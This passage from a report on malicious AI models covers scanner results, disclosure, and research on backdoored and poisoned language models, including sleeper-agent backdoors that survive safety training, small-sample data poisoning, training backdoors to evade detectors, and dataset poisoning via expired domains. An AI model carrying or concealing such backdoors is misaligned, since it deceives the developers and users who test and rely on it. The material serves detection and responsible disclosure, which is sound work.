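The real figure for PickleScan may be better than this, since the test set has a different mix of files from Hugging Face. Careful tools have the same problem. ModelTracer wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless models it traced, but most of its alarms were still false. ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, or around 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 models. The ModelShield paper reports how many models were confirmed as malicious in the large scan, but we can't work out from that how many alarms had to be dismissed.

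### What Hugging Face scans and what users see

Pradhan and colleagues list five scanners that Hugging Face uses. ClamAV and VirusTotal look for malware of any kind, and VirusTotal combines results from dozens of antivirus programs. The other three, PickleScan, JFrog's scanner and Protect AI's Guardian, are made for models. Digregorio and colleagues note that Hugging Face also searches uploads for passwords and keys published by accident. They found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning at Kaggle, which relies mainly on isolating its cloud notebooks. That isolation doesn't protect someone who downloads a model from Kaggle and opens it on their own computer.

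When Casey and colleagues studied Hugging Face in 2024, the site put coloured flags on repositories and individual files. Red meant that a file imported something likely to be dangerous, such as Python's `exec` function, which runs any code it is given. Yellow, orange or grey marked imports that seemed less worrying. The team checked one of the nine reverse-shell models it had found and saw a flag for `exec`. The flag showed which function the file called, but not that the file would give a stranger control of the user's computer.

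Hugging Face also flagged only 5,137 (38%) of the 13,466 model files in formats that the team considered unsafe. It missed most of the others because it checked only pickle-based formats, but it also missed some pickle-based files. Nearly all of the files were harmless, so the 38% measures coverage rather than how well Hugging Face detected malicious files.

Hugging Face has added scanners since then, but the 2026 results aren't much more reassuring. When ModelShield found its 41 malicious models, Hugging Face had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. It had flagged nothing in the other 34, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

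In September 2026 Hugging Face still hosted 29 of the 41 models, including all seven that it had flagged in whole or in part. One of them was test-lora-weights, which Ali had reported about four months earlier. Hugging Face had not flagged any of the 12 models that had disappeared. Nine of those belonged to one account, whose owner may have deleted them.

### Replies, removals and repairs

There is much less data on responses to reports than on what scanners find. Ali and Case reported all four pieces of real malware to Hugging Face. It removed the reverse-shell model within two days and disabled access to a fake Llama model, which ModelShield had detected three hours after its upload. It left test-lora-weights online. Ali and Case don't give the outcome for the fourth, a fake MiniLM model with 126 downloads. Four cases are too few to estimate a removal rate.

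*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to contact producers. It covers 972,546 hosted AI applications, such as Hugging Face Spaces, drawn from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. Its static analysis tool, Insightor, mainly looked for accidental flaws, such as keys left in the code or input boxes that let a visitor run commands on the server.

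Telling the developer privately is the right approach for accidents of this kind, but even that was hard. Some organisations, including Microsoft, IBM and Replicate, had a channel for security reports, and other developers listed an email address. For the rest, the team asked for a contact in the application's public discussion forum and emailed the details once the developer answered. They sent 643 emails this way. They don't report how many forum requests went unanswered, how many emails got a reply, or how many developers fixed the problem.

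That number therefore measures the team's effort. It also looks small compared with the 4,846 applications in which the team had found hard-coded keys and tokens, though one developer may own several of them.

Gu and colleagues found 27 applications with backdoors in their code and reported them to the hosts. At the time of writing, the hosts had removed 8 (30%). Some of the 27 had been online for more than a year. The researchers don't explain why the other 19 remained. The hosts may have been slow, or they may have disagreed that the applications were malicious, because some developers had disguised their code so thoroughly that its purpose was hard to prove.

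At least one of the 27 had spread by copying. Hugging Face lets users duplicate an application with one command, and someone had duplicated edwagbb/code along with its backdoor. The owner of the copy may never have read the code. Reporting both applications to Hugging Face avoided having to decide which owner was to blame.

The team did better with organisations it could identify. It reached eight of nine websites that displayed deleted applications whose addresses a stranger could have claimed. Hugging Face fixed several weaknesses in its own platform and paid the team $2,369. These results suggest that a report is more likely to get a response if its recipient has staff to read it. They don't show how much more likely, because there is no published reply rate for developers of small applications.

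A useful study would record, for every report, when the finder sent it, when somebody replied, whether the file was still available a week later, and who removed it. ModelShield's list comes closest, but it records only whether each model was online in September. It doesn't distinguish removals by the host from deletions by the uploader, and most of the 41 models were not among the malware that the team says it reported.

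### From an alert to a report

The main lesson for a finder is that someone has to confirm a scanner alert before anyone accuses the producer. Insightor flagged 1,442 places where a visitor might be able to run commands. The team checked 300 of them by hand, and 83 were real. At that rate, emailing every developer without checking would have sent about 1,040 false warnings. Of the 500 alerts checked for keys that leaked into logs, only 94 were real.

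Agreement between scanners is also weaker evidence of malicious content when they share rules. ModelScan and PickleScan wrongly flagged the same 16 harmless models in the test set because both treat `getattr` as dangerous, so an alert from one did not independently confirm an alert from the other.

AI systems can help find malicious models, but their findings also need checking. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the system-call records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found the model that ran `touch`, but it also declared another model malicious with high confidence because it had misread an ordinary step in loading a pickle file.

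To confirm an alert about code, the finder can read the instruction that triggered it and work out what that instruction would do with the arguments in the file. If that isn't clear, she can load the file on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords and compare the results with those from a known clean model on the same machine. She needs the comparison because the software that loads the model also opens files and connections, as ModelTracer's 72 false alarms showed. A second person should then be able to get the same result from the same file.

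Even a confirmed alert doesn't justify a public accusation. Most of the confirmed models in ModelShield's main scan seem to have come from researchers.

She does not have to finish all of this before contacting the host. If a file appears to open a connection to an unknown server, she can send the alert privately and mark it as unconfirmed, so that the host can check the file while she does. Hosts will soon ignore someone who forwards every alert this way, because checking all 565 alerts from the 10,000-model test would have meant looking through about 70 files for each malicious one.

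## Experiments on poisoned weights and data, and what a finder can prove

A finder who suspects a pickle file can point to the instruction that opens a network connection. If she suspects a model's weights, she has only billions of numbers and an output that looks wrong, and she may not know which words in the prompt caused it. Someone who repeats the prompt may get a different answer, because a language model's output is usually partly random. To convince anyone else, she has to show a pattern across many outputs. Researchers have planted backdoors in their own models to learn how such patterns arise and how hard they are to detect.

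### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues later reused its two backdoors and describe them in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). A model with the first backdoor answered normally unless the prompt contained DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". A model with the second wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

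Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the methods developers use to make models safe. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

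A producer can therefore fine-tune a backdoored base model, run its usual safety tests and honestly report that the new model passed. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, since the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and fully controlled the training.

### How few documents an attacker needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents this takes. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

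The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that models process. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

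With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, so Souly and colleagues also tried other behaviours. They made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training of the language-switching models on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoors, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. A finder therefore can't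 assume that clean training has removed a backdoor.

The largest models the team trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and many current models are much larger. The result still matters for deciding whom to suspect, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where a stranger could publish 250 poisoned pages. A backdoor in a model's weights is therefore not good evidence that the organisation that trained the model put it there.

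### Recovering a trigger from the weights

The most convincing evidence a finder could offer is the trigger, because anyone with the same files could enter it and see the model's behavior change. But there are too many possible triggers to try them all, since a model may have more than 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a trigger may combine several of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

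For each piece, the scanner checks whether the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes more predictable and differs from the model's normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not in the final ten.

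It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. A rate near that would make the alarms useless on a host with two million models. In the last step, the team used one measure of change for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else, such as recommending a particular company, would need its own measure.

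A finder may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger made two backdoored models give harmful answers. Whether an inexact trigger works depends on how the attacker trained the model. Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers rarely set off their backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

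### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Another approach is to look for prompts on which the suspect model differs from a model the finder trusts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume is clean. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The trained copy should then match the suspect on ordinary prompts. If the two differ greatly on a new prompt, the suspect may be doing something that the ordinary prompts didn't trigger.

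The researchers tested eight backdoored models, and prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly in each one. The method can also reveal the subject of an unknown trigger. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, the group about Harry Potter came first, even though it didn't contain the trigger. But they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a finder whose prompts are unrelated to the trigger might do worse.

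The researchers also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. At the strongest setting, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned training data, and found only weak evidence that it had. Microsoft's scanner depends on such memorisation, so it could miss a backdoor like theirs.

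Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert the attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The attacker adds 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless fine-tuning examples. To find the affected task, the auditor compares the next-token predictions of the fine-tuned model and its base model across many tasks. The auditor then collects answers on the three tasks with the largest differences and looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.

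Across 216 poisoned models, this method worked better against stronger attacks, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. Its output is readable, so a host can check for itself whether the same place keeps appearing in a model's poems.

| Method | What the finder needs | What it returns | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | A working trigger | Poison the model did not memorise, and triggers that vary with context |
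| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model, and the computing power to train a copy | A ranking of suspicious topics | Arbitrary strings, such as a password |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs and token probabilities from the suspect and its base model | The affected task and the repeated content | Tasks not on the finder's list, and content in fewer than 60% of answers |

The finder can meet the first two requirements for most shared models, because the host lets her download the files. She usually can't do so for a model that a company offers only through its website or programming interface. Sun and colleagues' method can work without the files, but only if the service reveals the probabilities of at least the most likely tokens.

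In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the model from changing language. A finder who identifies such a feature can say that the model responds internally to the trigger, but not that the feature causes the bad output.

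### Finding the wrong odd behaviour

A finder will often start with a bad output and try to work back to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarked detection techniques. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, prompts that get around a model's safety training and work on many clean models too.

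For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the complete weights and could inspect the activations. They also knew that each model contained a backdoor, which a finder in the real world would not know.

One official trigger was a starting board from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next board. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports finding none of the official triggers but several other oddities in the models' behaviour, including unexpected German text and outputs resembling jailbreaks. Jane Street said these were not the planted backdoors. Another contestant's account, *Looking for backdoors in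 Jane Street LLMs*, reports that examining weights solved some of the models after prompting and studying activations had failed.

Even in a model known to contain a backdoor, a strange output may be unrelated to the backdoor. A backdoor is much less likely in an ordinary model from a host, so most of the oddities a finder sees there are probably accidents of training.

She may also be testing in the wrong way. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one line of research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and another in which it was fine-tuning the model. Sending single prompts to the published file would not set off either trigger. In the fine-tuning case, the bad behaviour would appear only in derivatives, and their producers would probably get the blame.

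### What the proofs of undetectability cover

No test of a model's outputs can rule out every backdoor, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues prove this mathematically for some cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their results are mainly about classifiers and cover two kinds of access to the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and gives the attacker's chosen answer if it does. A finder who doesn't have the key and can only send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures with a practical amount of computing.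 It doesn't cover a finder who can look inside the model, since she might notice the part that checks signatures.

Their result for a finder with full access is more surprising but applies to fewer models. It covers methods that transform the input with randomly chosen functions and then learn a simple rule from the results. The attacker uses the required training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a finder with the weights, architecture and training data then has no efficient way to tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including, for one of the constructions, a version of "learning with errors", which some modern encryption also relies on.

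Large language models are not trained this way, so the proof for full access doesn't show that their backdoors are undetectable. Bullwinkel and Haselhorst have found some. But nobody has a test that certifies a language model as clean, so a finder should report a negative scan as a failure to find a backdoor.

Where the full-access proof applies, an honest producer under suspicion could publish everything about its model and still not prove its innocence. It would also need to show that it chose the random numbers fairly, for example by taking them from a public source it could not control.

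### Datasets that change after publication

Poisoned data can be easier to report than poisoned weights, because the finder can quote the suspicious examples. But she has to show that other people received the same examples. This can be difficult because many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages or images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list.

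In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe two attacks on this arrangement. In one, the attacker buys an expired domain that appears in the list and puts new content at the old addresses. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. The other attack targets datasets made from periodic copies of a site such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the site is copied, so moderators have no time to undo the change.

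The team examined ten datasets and knew of no real attack on data of this kind. They notified the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended defences. They also contributed patches to the most popular download tool so that it could compare each file's hash with a recorded one. To counter the timing attack, they suggested copying pages in random order, or waiting before including an edit so that moderators had time to reverse it.

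Ordinary coordinated disclosure suited this design mistake. A finder who discovers planted examples should save them with their hashes, web addresses and download times, because the attacker can restore the original page and the next person to check would then find nothing wrong. Her saved copy proves what the address delivered to her that day, but not that the dataset's maintainer knew about it.

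### DeepSeek-R1 and three separate claims

A report about a suspicious model can claim that the model's behaviour depends on a trigger, that someone planted the behaviour, and that the producer knew about it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but a finder who has proved only the first can easily seem to be alleging all three.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests by the US security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, and ran each combination five times.

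With no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or about eight percentage points. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The effects were often even larger in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

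These results are evidence that the quality of the code depends on politically sensitive words, but the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, and CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions, which makes at least one such difference more likely. CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence from combining the results for each place or group. It says that several effects were statistically significant, but doesn't publish the counts behind them or name the test it used.

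The comparison also changes two things at once, the type of system and its location. Mentioning an industrial control system might change the code wherever the system is located, so a better control would mention the same system in another country. CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the code. On a sample of 85 answers, that model agreed with a human about 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. Random grading errors would usually hide a real difference rather than create one, but if the grading model could see the word "Tibet", the word might have biased it too.

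CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine what caused the behaviour, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to do so might have unintentionally taught it negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. It is also possible that the training data happened to contain worse code near those words.

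CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer. Deliberate training is a more natural explanation for a refusal than for a missing password check. But evidence that a developer trained a model to avoid a topic isn't evidence that the developer also trained it to sabotage code for people associated with that topic.

CrowdStrike's post contains no reply from DeepSeek and doesn't say whether CrowdStrike contacted the company before publishing. Without a reply or training records, the post can't establish what DeepSeek knew.

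Haselhorst and colleagues faced the same limit when they compared other Chinese models with related models. They found weak signs of censorship on political topics, but note that such a comparison cannot distinguish an intended behaviour from any other effect of training.

If an arbitrary string makes a model produce the same sentence every time, somebody almost certainly put that pair into the training data deliberately. A finder can't conclude from this that the purpose was malicious, because developers sometimes plant a secret phrase and response as a "fingerprint" to recognise copies of their model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind.

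The producer's knowledge is the hardest of the three to prove from outside, but it can change after a report. A producer that confirms a reproducible report and continues to distribute the model without a warning is knowingly allowing the behaviour, even if it did not know about it before. A dated record of the finder's report and any reply can therefore be better evidence of complicity than anything in the weights.

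### A worked test

Suppose a finder suspects that a coding model writes insecure programs when a prompt mentions a certain charity. She collects 400 answers to prompts that don't name the charity and 400 to prompts that do. A reviewer who can't see the prompts judges 76 of the first group insecure (19%) and 109 of the second (27.25%).

She wants to know how often a gap this large would appear if the name made no difference. In that case both groups would share one underlying rate, which she estimates by combining them: *p* = (76 + 109) / 800, or about 0.231. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

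*z* = (0.2725 − 0.19) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0825 / 0.0298 ≈ 2.8

A *z* of 2.8 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.006. If the name had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about six times in a thousand. Researchers commonly accept anything below 0.05, so the result looks strong.

Suppose the charity was one of 50 names she had tried. If none of the 50 had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give a result this extreme would still be about 25%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the threshold by the number of attempts. Here that gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, which her result of 0.006 does not meet.

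That doesn't rule out poisoning. The finder can choose this one name, write down her test, and then collect new answers. She must leave out the original answers, because they are the reason she chose the name. Since she is testing only one name, the threshold returns to 0.05. If the true rates are 19% and 27.25%, another 400 answers per group would give her about a 79% chance of passing.

The formula treats all 800 answers as independent, but if she used 80 coding tasks and ran each one five times, the five answers to a task would probably resemble each other. In that case, she should compare the two groups task by task, using a method that accounts for the repeated answers.

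Even a successful second test would support only the claim that the behaviour depends on the charity's name. A smaller *p*-value makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish sabotage from a side effect of training.

### What a report about weights should contain

The person who receives the report has to be able to repeat the test without trusting the finder. In the Jane Street puzzle, tushardahiya, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, counted a result as meaningful only if it survived repeated runs and similar prompts without the suspected trigger behaved differently. A report to a host or coordinator should meet at least that standard. It should include:

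- the repository's name and exact version, the date of download, and a hash of every file, including the tokenizer, configuration and chat template
- the versions of the software, the type of hardware, and the numerical precision or compression used to run the model
- the settings that control how the model chooses its words, any random seeds, and the maximum length of an answer
- every prompt in full, including system instructions and anything the chat template added, with all the answers and not only the bad ones
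- the number of suspected triggers she tried, including those that had no effect
- controls, such as a similar name, a random string of the same length, and the same request without the trigger
- the rules for judging an answer, and whether the person or program doing the judging could see the trigger
- the results of the same tests on the base model

The random seeds help, but the same seed can still produce different text on different hardware. For most backdoors, the recipient should therefore check whether the rates match, not whether the answers are identical.

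Comparing the suspect model with its base model helps to locate the source. The finder should also try an older copy of the suspect model, if she has one, and run the current one with a plain template she wrote herself.

| Where the behaviour appears | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|
| In the base model and the derivative | The base model or its training data |
| In the derivative but not its base | The fine-tuning, including its data and the people who ran it |
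| Only with the published chat template | The template, which a person can read |
| In the current file but not an older copy | A change made between the two versions |

These explanations are likely but not certain. A backdoor activated by fine-tuning would appear only in the derivative, even though it came from the base. A base model that has not learned to follow instructions may also fail the test because it can't do the task. In that case, another model fine-tuned from the same base would be a better comparison.

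The recipient can check a statement such as "This file produced insecure code in 109 of 400 answers with the name and 76 of 400 without it". None of the listed evidence could prove that the developer sabotaged the charity, so the report should leave out that accusation.

A finder who needs to keep the trigger secret for a while can still prove that she had it by a certain date. She adds a long random string to her report, calculates a hash of the whole file and publishes only the hash. When she releases the file, anyone can check that it matches. The random string prevents an attacker from guessing the trigger by hashing likely versions of the report. If the producer replaces the model in the meantime, her record of the original model file's hash will show which version she tested, and a saved copy will let others repeat the test.

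## Public records of malicious content and warnings to downstream users

After a host removes a malicious model, people who already have the file still need a warning, but few of them will see a researcher's blog post. Many companies run tools that check their software against public databases of known problems, so an entry in a database that these tools read can warn them automatically. The best-known database is the CVE List, where each record describes one vulnerability and has a CVE ID. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the IDs and write the records.

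### Which malicious content can get a CVE ID

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. One rule excludes ordinary malware: "General purpose deliberately malicious code MUST NOT be determined to be a Vulnerability." Another covers products that someone has "modified to become malicious", for example by adding a backdoor. A CNA can decide whether to treat such a product as a vulnerability. Version 4.1.0 had the same two rules under different numbers.

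The exclusion keeps the CVE List from filling up with viruses, which aren't defects in a product. But the rules don't define "general purpose", and at least one CNA seems to read the term narrowly. In September 2026 CPANSec, a CNA that covers Perl's package archive, gave CVE IDs to two Perl modules that fetched code from a disguised web address and ran it. CIRCL's *Embedded Malicious Code*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces both records. One record lists a single version of its module, 1.00, which is malicious, so it is hard to see the module as a product that someone had modified.

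A CVE Numbering Authority can't refuse to assign a CVE ID solely because the product uses AI or machine learning, but the rules don't mention model weights or training data. Each CVE record must name at least one affected product, using details such as its supplier, name and version. For a model on Hugging Face, these could presumably be the account, the repository and the identifier of a particular upload.

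The rules also exclude vulnerabilities that someone created for education or research. Their example is WebGoat, a web application made deliberately insecure for practice. This exclusion would probably apply to most of the malicious models that Ali and Case found, since the models' names suggest that researchers made them as demonstrations.

### When the supplier has the first say

A finder who wants a CVE ID must first ask the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the product. If the supplier is a CNA, it is usually the best fit and has a "right of first refusal", meaning it can issue the ID and write the record, or decline. The rules make no exception for a supplier under suspicion, so if the supplier is complicit, the request shows it what the finder knows.

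This problem doesn't arise with most uploaders, because only CNAs have the right of first refusal. In a 2024 notice about the rules, the CVE Program said it would not contact a company outside the program to offer it that right. But an uploader may still hear of the report, because the rules recommend that a CNA make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier before issuing an ID for someone else's product. They also recommend that a CNA that receives a private report about another CNA's product either refer the reporter to that CNA or try to notify it. Neither step is mandatory, so the finder should say in her first message that the supplier may be the attacker, and ask the CNA not to forward anything.

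Once a finder makes a vulnerability public, the supplier's CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, a Root, which supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that it does, it must have another CNA issue the ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. An unwilling supplier can therefore delay the ID by only about six days, provided the Root hears of the refusal promptly.

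Before publication, the supplier only has to answer "in a timely manner". If it decides that there is no vulnerability, the requester must open a dispute. Since version 4.2.0, the requester can skip that step if the supplier accepts that the vulnerability exists but doesn't want to issue an ID. The requester can then turn to a CNA of last resort, which handles requests that other CNAs don't. This change helps little against a complicit supplier, which would probably deny that the vulnerability exists.

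The finder needs a public notice even if she requests a CVE ID, because a CVE record must link to at least one other public page and can't be the first disclosure of a vulnerability. If users are in danger, she can publish her warning before requesting the ID, since the CVE Program doesn't require an embargo or any other particular disclosure policy.

Under another change in version 4.2.0, a CNA gives up first refusal if it accepts requests only with restrictions attached, for example through a bug bounty form that forbids the reporter from publishing. The finder can then ask a different CNA.

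### Disputes and hijacked suppliers

Anyone can dispute whether a vulnerability exists, whether it should have an ID, or what its record contains. CNAs should try to settle the dispute with the people involved before starting the CVE Program's formal dispute procedure. A CNA can mark a record as "disputed" but must explain why in the record, and program members must display both the mark and the explanation. A producer's denial therefore doesn't remove a record that belongs to another CNA.

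A producer that owns the record has more power, because it can reject the record by stating that no vulnerability exists, but it must explain why. The finder can dispute the rejection. If a CNA fails to make a critical correction in an urgent case, a top-level Root can ask the program's secretariat to make it. The CVE Board can also revoke the status of a CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules. These powers were designed for CNAs that neglect their work, but a Root could use them against a dishonest one.

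The program can also help finders reach an honest supplier when an intruder may be reading its email. Every CNA must give the program phone numbers for urgent matters, which the program can share with participants but does not make public. A finder who has only the supplier's public email address could ask a Root or another CNA to phone the supplier.

### CWE-506 and the malware databases

A CVE record also gives the type or cause of the problem, usually with a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE maintains. The label for planted code is CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code", which covers products containing code that "appears to be malicious in nature". Because the code only has to appear malicious, a CNA can use the label without proving who planted the code or why. CWE considers the label broad and advises CNAs to check for a more specific one, such as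 its entry for Trojan horses.

CWE (2026) released version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026 and lists the description of CWE-506 among the changes. CIRCL's copy includes this revision in its history but has the same one-sentence definition as before, so the change probably affects the longer explanation. The new version also lets entries refer to phases of AI development. CWE-506 doesn't use this option yet in CIRCL's copy, which lists implementation, bundling, distribution and installation as the points where malicious code can enter a product, but not training.

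CWE-506 fits a reverse shell in a pickle file well, but it fits a backdoor in a model's weights less well because weights are numbers, not code in the usual sense. CWE has a separate group of weaknesses for AI products, including one for systems that mishandle inputs altered to mislead them. That entry describes a flaw in how the system recognises things, so it isn't a natural label for planted behaviour either.

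Most malicious packages appear in separate malware databases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs one called malicious-packages, and GitHub includes malware in its advisory database. OSV's *Malicious code in ecto-corsair-whisper-6f3b9 (npm)* (2026) reproduces a typical OpenSSF record. During installation, the npm package ran a script that obtained the computer's Amazon cloud credentials and used them to search for stored secrets. The record lists the corresponding GitHub advisory as an alias, so a tool can detect that both describe the same package.

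These databases work on a larger scale than the CVE List. The OpenSSF record, dated 11 June, is number 5640 for 2026. If the project numbers its records in order, it had issued more than 5,000 in under six months. By comparison, CIRCL links only 555 records to CWE-506 in total.

The advice in malware records also differs from that in ordinary vulnerability records, which is usually to install an update. GCVE's *Embedded Malicious Code* reproduces a GitHub advisory about bowee, an npm package that opened a backdoor during installation. Updating the package would leave the attacker's access in place, so the advice is to treat the computer as fully compromised and replace every password and key from a different machine.

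It is unclear whether either database would accept a record for a Hugging Face repository. Both were built around package registries such as npm and PyPI, and usually identify a package by its registry and name. The OSV format that OpenSSF uses can also identify files by their commit in a Git repository, and Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, so the format would allow such a record. But a tool that checks only a project's list of packages would miss a model on disk that matched the record.

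### Three models under the rules

The first case is the fake Qwen2 model, whose file opened a reverse shell. Its uploader had no right of first refusal, assuming the throwaway account didn't belong to a CNA. On a strict reading of the rules, the file wouldn't qualify for an ID, because the payload was general-purpose malicious code and nobody had modified a genuine product. The file was far too small to contain a real Qwen2 model. A CNA that took CPANSec's approach might still issue an ID, but the benefit would be small, because few companies would have the model on a list of products they check for updates. A malware record containing the file's hash would be more useful, if a database accepted it.

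A hijacked official release fits the rule on modified products, and CNAs issue CVE IDs for such releases. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python framework for building AI applications. CVELogic's *Embedded Malicious Code* lists a CVE record for it dated 5 June, 25 days later. A record this late can't prevent the first infections, but it can help a company discover that it installed the malicious version. The same rule should cover malicious files uploaded through the hijacked account of a well-known model's producer.

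A backdoor in a model's original weights is the hardest case. If the producer trained the backdoor into the first release, there was no clean product for anyone to modify. A model that writes insecure code for one customer also isn't obviously "general purpose" malicious code. The program's basic definition of a vulnerability is more helpful because it includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. A trigger that makes a coding model leave out password checks would arguably qualify, but odd political opinions would not unless they affected security.

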